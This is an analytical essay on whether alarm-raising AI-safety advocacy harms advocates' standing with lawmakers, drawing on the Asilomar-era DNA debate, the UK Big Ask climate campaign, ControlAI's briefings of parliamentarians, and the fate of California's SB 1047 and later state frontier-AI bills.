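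Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in the autumn of 1977. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) and Distillations both credit the scientists' campaign. The National Library of Medicine puts more weight on divisions within Congress, and Zimmerman also blamed a "deluge" of amendments and inertia. No federal law passed. In West Germany, resistance from research organisations defeated a planned law in 1980, according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. Organised scientists therefore probably had real power to block rules on their own work, although Congress might have failed to pass Kennedy's bill even without their opposition.

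The scientists' cause suffered most visibly when some of them broke their own rules. In November 1977 Senator Adlai Stevenson III, who had little appetite for heavy regulation, held a hearing about a laboratory in San Francisco. Researchers there had copied an insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and they later destroyed the copies and started again. The NIH learned of it only when a journalist called. Stevenson warned the researchers that if Congress now passed laws, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. They had undermined the main argument against legislation, that scientists could be trusted to police themselves, which Stevenson had been inclined to accept. The damage didn't last long enough to lead to a law.

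Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines almost entirely over the following years. The early warnings didn't ruin his reputation, even though the feared epidemic never came. One reason may be that the scientists asked in their 1974 letter for time to study a possible danger and didn't predict a disaster. When later studies found no harm, they could change their minds without admitting to a false claim. A less flattering explanation is that their new message suited the universities and the young biotechnology companies, so few powerful people had reason to remind Congress of the old one.

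Colleagues treated these scientists more harshly than lawmakers did. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and later called himself a "jackass" for doing so. The Harvard Crimson reported that junior faculty at Harvard risked their careers by objecting to the research, and quoted the biologist Ursula Goodenough, who had dropped out of the debate because of the pressure. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the NIH at the time, described half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety" in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

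It's debatable whether the alarm was a mistake. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most, and he thinks the scientists' openness about possible hazards increased public trust. Berg said "we bungled things" but was proud of Asilomar in old age. The case does contain a warning for people who worry about alerting politicians to a technology, because the scientists couldn't control what politicians did with the alarm and spent years fighting the consequences. However, those politicians wanted to regulate the technology more strictly than the scientists did, not to race ahead with it.

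### The Big Ask

The British environmental group Friends of the Earth ran a campaign more like a modern push for an AI law. In April 2005 it drafted a bill that would have required the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3 percent every year, according to the group's *The Big Ask*. The following month it launched a public campaign with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead.

Carter and Childs (2016), in *The Big Ask*, call this demand "simple but radical". No country had a binding national climate law of this kind. The campaign's methods were much more conventional. About 200,000 people wrote to their members of Parliament (MPs), and more than a hundred other organisations joined a supporting coalition.

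Supporters asked MPs to sign an Early Day Motion, a short statement that MPs can put their names to but that Parliament hardly ever debates. A Labour MP proposed it, and Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Welsh nationalist MPs were among the first to second it (UK Parliament, 2005). Of the 415 MPs who signed, three later withdrew, leaving 412, or 64 percent of the House of Commons. An MP gives up very little by signing, so many of the 412 might not have fought for the bill, but their support suggests that a radical request from a pressure group hadn't made MPs unwilling to be associated with the subject.

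By October 2006 the Labour government had agreed to introduce a climate bill. The Conservatives, whose new leader David Cameron was trying to win over environmentally minded voters, pressed for a tough one. Their environment spokesman called for annual targets and an independent commission in a motion that November, *Climate Change* (UK Parliament, 2006). The Climate Change Act became law in November 2008 with support from nearly all MPs. It set a target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050 and created an independent committee, but it used five-year limits on emissions instead of the annual cuts the campaign had asked for.

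Carter and Childs conclude in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur* that the campaign played a "critical role". Childs works for Friends of the Earth, so he isn't a neutral judge, though Carter is an academic at the University of York. They also say the campaign took advantage of a political opportunity that arose in 2006. Even without the campaign, competition between the two main parties would have made some climate law more likely. The campaign probably contributed most clearly by having a specific bill ready when the parties started competing, much as the Center for AI Policy hoped to have its text ready for a crisis.

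Friends of the Earth kept its standing. It has since taken the government to court twice over its climate plans, winning both times. Environmental campaigners in general still have access to Parliament. WWF reports that around 5,000 people met 200 MPs at one event in 2025.

The agreement between the parties didn't last. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Act, and in *Defend the Climate Change Act* The Climate Coalition asks supporters to lobby their MPs to save it. The change came 17 years after the law passed, so the original campaigners' conduct probably didn't cause it. Still, winning support from every party at the start doesn't prevent partisan association later.

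An AI campaign may not go as smoothly. Most MPs already accepted in 2005 that climate change was a problem, whereas many lawmakers still need convincing that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Act also places its main duty on the government rather than on companies. A law requiring AI developers to get a licence would give a few rich firms a much stronger reason to organise against it.

### Which campaigns people remember

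People remember these campaigns because they won something or because someone famous took part. The same selection problem affects an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, who compare ControlAI's work in Parliament with eight other British campaigns, including the Big Ask, and acknowledge that all eight were well known and relatively successful.

A sample like this can badly mislead. Suppose 100 campaigns offend lawmakers and five of them succeed. If historians write about all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, a reader will conclude that half of all such campaigns succeed, when the real figure is 5 percent. The reader also can't tell from the histories how many failures are missing.

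The historical record may overstate or understate the personal harm to advocates. A Senate summons or a lost security clearance makes news, so famous cases could exaggerate how often advocates are seriously punished. But when a lawmaker quietly stops returning an unknown campaigner's calls, there is no record for historians to find.

Occasionally there is clear evidence that a campaign damaged itself. In May 2012 the Heartland Institute, an American group that opposes climate regulation, put up a billboard in Chicago that associated belief in global warming with the Unabomber, a terrorist who had killed three people with mail bombs. Rep. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican, threatened to pull out of speaking at the group's conference. Heartland removed the billboard within a day, but several corporate donors withdrew their support, and staff who worked on insurance policy left to start their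 own organisation. Heartland's policy demands hadn't changed, so its allies were evidently reacting to how it campaigned. Green-Lowe thinks any competent advocate can avoid this sort of mistake.

To get a fairer sample, a researcher would have to choose campaigns before knowing how they turned out. The British motions would be a good start, because Parliament keeps records of motions that attracted a handful of signatures as well as the one that attracted 412. The researcher could take every motion from 2005 that called for a new law, find the groups behind them, and check which groups got a law, which could still get meetings a few years later, and which had disappeared.

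## What advocates report from meetings with lawmakers

Some AI safety groups have published accounts of meetings with lawmakers in which they talked openly about extinction and asked for strong AI legislation. The advocates wrote these accounts themselves, often while seeking donations, and the accounts leave out the lawmakers who refused to meet them. No experiment has tested whether this approach offends lawmakers or damages advocates' credibility.

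### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The fullest account is Leticia García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She leads the British campaign of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staffers only. About 42 percent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started.

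ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a short public statement. It opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signers agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI.

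When ControlAI first showed the text to a number of staffers and MPs, they all warned that nobody would sign a statement with the word "extinction" in it. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, according to lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

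The failed prediction that nobody would sign is probably the most useful evidence in the British record, because it came from people who worked in Parliament. Advice to avoid the subject of extinction usually relies on the same kind of insider judgment. They could still have been right that some of their colleagues would think less of anyone who asked, since the number of signatures doesn't measure that.

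The statement is also easier to sign than it first appears. Signers only acknowledge that eminent people have warned of extinction, without predicting it themselves. The government had already promised regulation, so an MP from the governing party is just asking it to keep that promise. The signatures are good evidence that many lawmakers will tolerate talk of extinction, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to a proposed ban. García Martínez reports that ControlAI moved on to the case for a ban once parliamentarians understood the issue better, and that some MPs have since called for one in debates and newspaper articles.

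ControlAI's later briefings seem to have gone better than its early ones, whereas they should have gone worse if it had been getting a bad name in Parliament. García Martínez (2025) reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three lawmakers had signed after her first 70 or so briefings, or about 23 people. Across roughly 160 meetings in total, the rate was 48.5 percent, or about 78 signatures. That leaves about 55 signatures from the later 90 meetings, a rate of 61 percent.

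The later lawmakers were probably friendlier to begin with, so the higher rate doesn't show that the briefings became more persuasive. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to get, and once there were 40 or 50, they started introducing her to colleagues. Those introductions are good evidence that the briefings didn't hurt her access, because politicians presumably don't introduce their colleagues to a visitor who embarrassed them.

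ControlAI's campaign is gaining signatures more slowly than it did at first. It passed 100 in December 2025, when Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* covered it, after averaging about eight a month over the first year. It added at most five a month over the next five months, and at the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the total at "more than 125". The slowdown could mean that ControlAI has run out of the most sympathetic parliamentarians, that its staff have switched from collecting names to working on legislation, or that resistance is growing.

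### What the signers did next

Signing commits a politician to little, so their later actions are a better guide to whether they mind being associated with the subject. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one of them about an international moratorium. In March the MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with the group's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

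Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalists co-sponsored the amendment. They included John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who agree on little else. There was no sign of partisan association at that point. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

A commenter on Alfour's essay about respectability was unimpressed by the campaign. He counted only 35 of the 650 members of the Commons among the 112 people who had signed by then. He looked up five of the 35 at random. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing about AI that he could find or talked about issues like deepfakes and data centres. He also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a motion about AI chatbots that February, so 35 names on a statement critical of AI didn't seem like much to him.

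Alfour replied that the signatures were meant to show only that experts had been wrong to warn ControlAI that politicians wouldn't be receptive to talk of extinction or binding regulation. Both have a point, since the commenter was asking whether the campaign had achieved much and Alfour was asking whether its message had put people off, which matters more for backlash. Still, four out of five signers stayed silent, which could mean that some MPs will sign a statement about extinction but don't want to be known for it.

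Another commenter called ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes misleading and suspected that the real motive was to slow down AI. Alfour denied that it was misleading. The complaint came from inside the AI safety world, so it isn't evidence of how lawmakers react, but Samin expected advocates who lead with a lesser concern to arouse this kind of suspicion.

Lawmakers have given few accounts of their own. One is from Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who has helped lead the campaign. She told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite admitting that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that she wanted the government to formally recognise it as a security threat. She also complained that Britain was "being left behind" in AI development, and said that success for her would include serious investment in British AI.

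These views are compatible, because someone can want more AI in hospitals but no superintelligence. But people who worry about alerting politicians to AI's power will notice that a leading supporter of the campaign wants her country to build more AI. Berger also thought it significant that the new prime minister had appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, though her account doesn't connect that decision to ControlAI.

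### Comparison with other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding. They declare a conflict of interest because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied their figures on its campaign and had the chance to comment on a draft. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that ControlAI needs about $50 million a year for a real chance at an international ban.

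Six of the eight campaigns recruited members of Parliament. The other two were Greenpeace's, which collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's, which targeted local councillors. The last column below shows each yearly rate divided by the comparison's rough estimate of how many people worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | What parliamentarians did | Number | Per year | Per worker per year |
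|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on superintelligence | 125 in 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| The Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 in 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 in 1 year | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 in 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | about 50 in 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
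| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 at its peak, after 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined groups on international development | 375 in 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI recruited quickly by these standards. Zero Hour's figure could be anywhere from 22 to 45, depending on whether one or two people did the work, so it's unclear whether ControlAI was more efficient, as lgonza and the co-author claim.

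The comparison is indirect evidence that lawmakers are not strongly averse to the message. The other campaigns worked on familiar subjects, often with insiders or celebrities on their side. If the word "extinction" repelled most parliamentarians, ControlAI should have been among the slowest. But the campaigns asked for different things, so even a large difference in speed would be hard to interpret.

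ControlAI has had far less access to ministers than to ordinary parliamentarians. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, the industry had 314 meetings and ControlAI had none.

This was not necessarily a snub, since ControlAI mostly aimed at backbenchers and peers, and other groups outside the industry did badly too. Industry voices outnumbered all others at that department by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office, and its *Campaign Statement* says it presented a full draft bill there. Still, the gap limits what the signatures can show, because the people who signed were mostly free to lend their names to a cause, while the ministers who would have to write the law and defend it against the companies rarely heard from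 the campaign directly.

### What the refusals might hide

About half of the politicians who met with advocates then signed, compared with a reported 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That percentage implies a total of about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Westminster chambers alone, but 32 of the 125 signers are from the devolved legislatures. Including the 279 seats in those legislatures lowers the share to about 7.4 percent.

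Much of the gap exists because ControlAI hasn't met most parliamentarians. But those who accept a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. Suppose 200 out of 1,400 parliamentarians are sympathetic, and half of them agree to a meeting, compared with 5 percent of the others. Of those who meet, suppose 70 percent of the sympathetic ones sign afterwards, and about 13 percent of the others.

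| Group | Total | Meet the advocate | Sign afterwards | Would sign if everyone had a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 200 | 100 | 70 | 140 |
| Others | 1,200 | 60 | 8 | 160 |
| All | 1,400 | 160 | 78 | 300 |

In this invented example, 49 percent of those who meet the advocate sign, which is close to the rate ControlAI reports. If the advocate met everyone, only 21 percent would sign. The reported rate is accurate, but a donor who expected half of Parliament to sign would be expecting more than twice as many signatures as the advocate would get.

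The campaign could also have offended many lawmakers without changing these numbers. In the example, 1,240 parliamentarians never have a meeting. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, writes that the group began with cold outreach to all British lawmakers, so most of the 1,240 presumably got an invitation. If they all missed the email or were too busy, the campaign did no harm. But if a tenth of them read it and decided that AI safety campaigners were cranks, 124 parliamentarians would think worse of the cause, about as many as signed. ControlAI would report the same results in both cases.

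Another 82 people in the example had a meeting but didn't sign, and advocates can't easily tell what they thought either. Like congressional aides, parliamentarians seldom criticise a visitor to their face, so García Martínez looks for signs of approval, such as a signature, an introduction or an offer to sponsor an event. This is sensible, but when there are no such signs, he can't tell whether a parliamentarian was bored or appalled.

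She also "relentlessly" chased people who hadn't replied, and reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her. This is mild evidence that persistence doesn't offend people, though someone annoyed by a fourth email usually deletes it without replying.

Openly hostile accounts from lawmakers are hard to find. The sceptical remarks on record come from García Martínez's own account. A staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and a parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any AI system that was too dangerous. Both remarks expressed disbelief rather than offence. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that lawmakers aren't offended, because a politician gains nothing by publicly attacking a small non-profit. Congressional aides did complain to a reporter about aggressive Harvard lobbyists in the 1970s, but Harvard was a powerful university.

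ControlAI could settle some of this by publishing figures it probably already has: how many lawmakers it invited, how many refused outright, and how many of those who declined to sign would accept a second meeting. The last figure would be especially useful, because people who disagree with an advocate but still respect them will often talk to them again.

### Asking for a ban in Canada and the United States

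ControlAI's Canadian campaign asks more of lawmakers than its British one, because signers call on their government to negotiate an international regime that would prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 MPs and senators supported it when it launched in 2026. The signers include Liberal and Conservative MPs, several senators, and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's MPs, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

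ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. If all the early supporters had a briefing, about a quarter of those briefed had signed by the launch, compared with about half in Britain. The lower share in Canada could mean that a stronger demand makes people less willing to sign, but the Canadian campaign was also much newer, and the two counts may not cover the same period. Politicians from several parties still endorsed a ban, and ControlAI kept its access to lawmakers, since Canadian parliamentary committees invited its staff to testify.

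ControlAI's work in Germany is at an early stage, with a single employee. Its German statement lists one supporter by name, Matthias David Mieves.

In the United States, ControlAI also asks for a global ban, and it refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they don't address extinction. By the spring of 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, with little more than one person doing the work. Advocates' accounts differ slightly on how long this took. The comparison by lgonza and a co-author gives about nine months, while *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* gives five.

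ControlAI's American figures count meetings but, unlike its British figures, don't include a signing rate. They show that congressional offices will listen to someone who wants to ban superintelligence, but not what the offices thought of the idea or whether they would listen again.

Orpheus's meetings with congressional aides in 2023 also went well, but the message was milder. Orpheus told hath that superintelligence and loss of control came up only as part of a longer list of dangers, and that Orpheus would emphasise them more if doing it again. The friendly reception is therefore mainly evidence of how aides respond to a general warning about security.

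Orpheus found roughly four strong allies, which is 6 to 8 percent of the number of meetings. That is far below ControlAI's signing rate, but being a strong ally is a much higher standard than signing, and many of ControlAI's signers probably wouldn't meet it.

Orpheus found people in Congress less discouraging than people in AI governance, who often seemed too dismissive of newcomers and whose culture discouraged advocates from saying exactly what they believed. Orpheus favours directness, but thought it reasonable to fear that socially inept newcomers could harm existing efforts, and expected some Washington insiders to lose some of their influence if they were completely direct.

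### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI, and by its own count had more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. Its staff often found that the people they met knew little about the issues. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe as recalling that at least five offices were very surprised to learn, in December 2024, that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a lawmaker's local office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

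The Center also had some successes that suggest offices didn't find it embarrassing. It says three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more powers. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors' offices quoted it by name in their press releases. Lawmakers don't need a small non-profit's endorsement, and presumably wouldn't publicize one from a group with a bad reputation. These were changes to other people's bills, though, and much more modest than the licensing law the Center wanted most. Its staff have admitted they don't really know how much impact it had.

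The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In his appeal that year, Green-Lowe wrote that traditional donors hadn't funded it, but their reasons are poorly documented. Former staff have acknowledged hiring too quickly, putting people in unsuitable roles and disagreeing about the group's direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Former staff also heard secondhand that problems like these mattered more to funders than any general objection to advocacy. Some funders worry that advocacy can backfire, but there is no documented case of one turning the Center down because it had offended Congress. The closure is therefore poor evidence for either side.

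### How advocates say one should behave

Most of the advice in these accounts is about keeping credibility. García Martínez starts a briefing with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She then goes through the list of people who signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She does this because the listener has no reason to believe a policy adviser who announces that AI could cause extinction.

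This fits the Bayes' rule example, in which a speaker loses less trust by giving a warning if the listener already finds the danger plausible. Some parliamentarians object that company bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak out, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

She also recommends that advocates tell lawmakers when a question is outside their expertise and how certain they are about a claim. Everyone who visits Parliament tries to sound confident, so confidence alone isn't good evidence that someone is right. Orpheus likewise thought advocates should know a lot of facts about AI and hedge when a question goes beyond what they know. Neither has tested this advice, but it fits with how much more a false claim hurts an advocate's credibility than a true one helps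 it.

García Martínez found that party made little difference to how politicians reacted, though she had expected Conservatives and Labour to react quite differently. Their reactions depended more on whether they had studied computer science, had worked on other problems that need countries to cooperate, or had a child in the tech industry. She gives every party the same message, because politicians will notice if an advocate's story changes with the audience.

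That may be harder in Washington. In later reflections, Orpheus advised advocates to explain how a policy would serve American interests, since many officials see new technology mainly as a contest with rival countries. Advocates can change their emphasis for each listener without changing their claims, but this takes some care.

The advice with the most independent support is to bring a specific request. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible next steps earlier in the meeting. In another country, congressional aides asked Orpheus for a draft bill.

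## State AI bills after the defeat of a strong one

Advocates can stay on good terms with lawmakers and still damage their cause by losing a public fight. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. Leicht predicted in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* that the defeat would make safety laws harder to pass everywhere.

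Leicht reasoned that politicians elsewhere think of California as left-wing, keen on regulation and unusually well informed about AI. If even California wouldn't enact a bill that its supporters called minimal, a politician who knew less about AI might conclude that the case for any such law was weak. He also expected lawmakers elsewhere to doubt that they could enforce their rules on companies based in California, and opponents to quote Newsom against any bill that used computing power to decide which AI models it covered. He expected the alliance of companies, open-source developers and sceptical academics that had formed against SB 1047 to be ready much earlier next time. He didn't think this proved that the attempt had been a mistake.

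Even if Green-Lowe is right that waiting doesn't avoid opposition, a bill that loses can still leave a bad precedent. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI since SB 1047's defeat, and several people who fought over that bill took part, so Leicht's predictions can be checked, at least roughly.

### What SB 1047 required

The bill came partly from an amateur's pitch. According to Astral Codex Ten, an advocate who hadn't realised that states had senators planned her pitch to State Senator Scott Wiener in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart.

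In California, the outside groups that promote a bill are called its sponsors. This bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on corporate power. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, Economic Security California Action wanted AI and cloud companies to publish their prices and charge small firms fairly. The final bill left those rules out.

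The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write and publish a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut it down. The bill also would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026.

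Many supporters presented the defeated bill as modest. Four well-known professors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told state leaders that it was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it required no licence (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Leicht thought such reassurances made the defeat worse, because losing a minimal bill looks worse than losing an ambitious one.

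OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce and most technology trade groups. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill.

The amendments removed some of the most unpopular parts. An early version required developers to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office that could charge them fees. In the final version, they only had to send the attorney general a signed statement. But Wiener also moved the start of the audits up from 2028 to 2026.

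### What politicians objected to

The bill first passed the Senate in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis. At the end of August the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The Senate noes rose by eight, while the ayes fell by only two. The Senate has 40 seats, so most of the new noes must have come from senators who hadn't voted in May. The campaign against the bill seems to have got undecided senators to take a side more than it changed supporters' minds.

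Views on the bill did not split much by party at that point. Most of the yes votes came from Democrats, but FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also lists yes votes from the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, and the bill's best-known political opponents were Democrats.

One of them was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She told Wiener in a letter that she rarely commented on state bills but was doing so because this one had moved faster than she expected (House Science Committee Democrats 2024). This suggests that Green-Lowe's claim about timing needs correcting. Wiener had introduced the bill in February, but some powerful opponents only stepped in once it looked likely to pass, as the theory of counteractive lobbying predicts.

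Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was in its infancy and the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks", according to CalChamber (2024). Wiener replied that the developers themselves acknowledged the risks and complained that opponents kept dismissing the bill's supporters as "doomers".

A week later she and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they saw "very little public safety benefit" in it. They also worried about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection that it's unreasonable to expect a developer to control everything users do with its products.

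Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)). Politico reported a possible electoral motive: Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied this on KQED, a San Francisco radio station.

These statements contain no complaint about how the advocates behaved, and Pelosi credited the bill with good intentions. But "ill-informed" and "hypothetical" are criticisms of the factual case for the bill, so the campaign may have made its backers somewhat less credible without causing much offence. The harshest language came from lobbyists. A director at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said the legislature was relying on "science fiction fantasies" (Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047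 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*).

Poor drafting may have caused some of the damage. The bill attracted criticism partly because its first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal terms that alarmed open-source developers, according to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024). Wiener removed or rewrote much of this by August, but the opposition had already organised. This fits Levin's point that a complicated request gives advocates more chances to look naive. A simpler first draft might have avoided some of the opposition without weakening the bill's safety requirements.

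The episode didn't permanently turn every critic against safety laws. Rep. Scott Peters signed the letter asking for a veto, but two years later, in 2026, he publicly thanked civil society advocates for improving the federal FRONTIER Act, even though the bill he had opposed was the most prominent their movement had produced. He may always have preferred a federal law, as Lofgren said she did when she praised the veto.

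### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict rules even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

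In his veto message, Newsom rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the matter to Washington. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". A politician elsewhere who read the message would find little support for the idea that the case for safety law is weak. But many people presumably heard about the veto without reading the message, and opponents could cite the veto without mentioning his reasons. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer Policies*, an essay from the conservative think tank AEI, argued for research in place of rules based on hypothetical risks.

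Newsom also announced that he would work with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and other experts on a scientific analysis of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so advocates had some reason to fear that the group would be a way to quietly drop AI regulation.

*SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a supporter's post responding to the veto, predicted that there might be no second attempt, since bills that come back year after year usually have a powerful interest group behind them. It also predicted that other states wouldn't imitate the bill unless the same people and organisations pushed for it there.

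### What the second California bill kept

Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025. They recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener had already introduced a narrow new bill, SB 53, and expanded it that summer to include many of the recommendations. Encode, Economic Security California Action, and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

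The two bills compare as follows.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers covered | Anyone who trains such a model | Anyone who trains such a model, but most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish | Write, follow and publish |
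| Release of a new model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | No duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Cloud companies | Must check customers who buy enough computing power to train such a model | No duty |
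| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, mainly staff who work on serious risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its requirements to reduce the danger. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million.

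Giving up the release ban may have been a smaller loss than it seems. Kohler and Klaus point out that American law already requires companies to take reasonable care not to harm others, and that SB 1047 mostly spelled out what this meant for AI. But courts usually apply that duty only after someone has been hurt, while SB 1047 would have let the attorney general act on an imminent threat.

SB 53 also undermines Newsom's explanation of the veto, because he signed it despite two features he had criticised in the earlier bill. It still uses computing power to decide which models are covered, and it doesn't distinguish between risky and harmless uses. Leicht suspected that the official reasons for the veto were partly political messaging, and he seems to have been right. He had also warned that Newsom's message would make computing thresholds a political liability, but Newsom approved one within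 a year.

The more important changes were probably the lighter duties and the weaker opposition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's, but didn't fight the bill as it had fought SB 1047, and Meta called the new law a positive step. Trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. This counts against Green-Lowe's suggestion that the total amount of opposition is roughly fixed. Some opposition returned with the new bill, but the amount depended on what the bill required.

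### New York copies the defeated bill

The best test of Leicht's claim is whether legislators in other states avoided the ideas in SB 1047. New York's legislature drew on them when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by wide margins in June 2025, less than nine months after the veto. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the bill.

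The version they passed used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It required a safety plan and a report within 72 hours of a serious incident. It also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Policymakers elsewhere therefore kept more of the defeated bill than California did in its own replacement.

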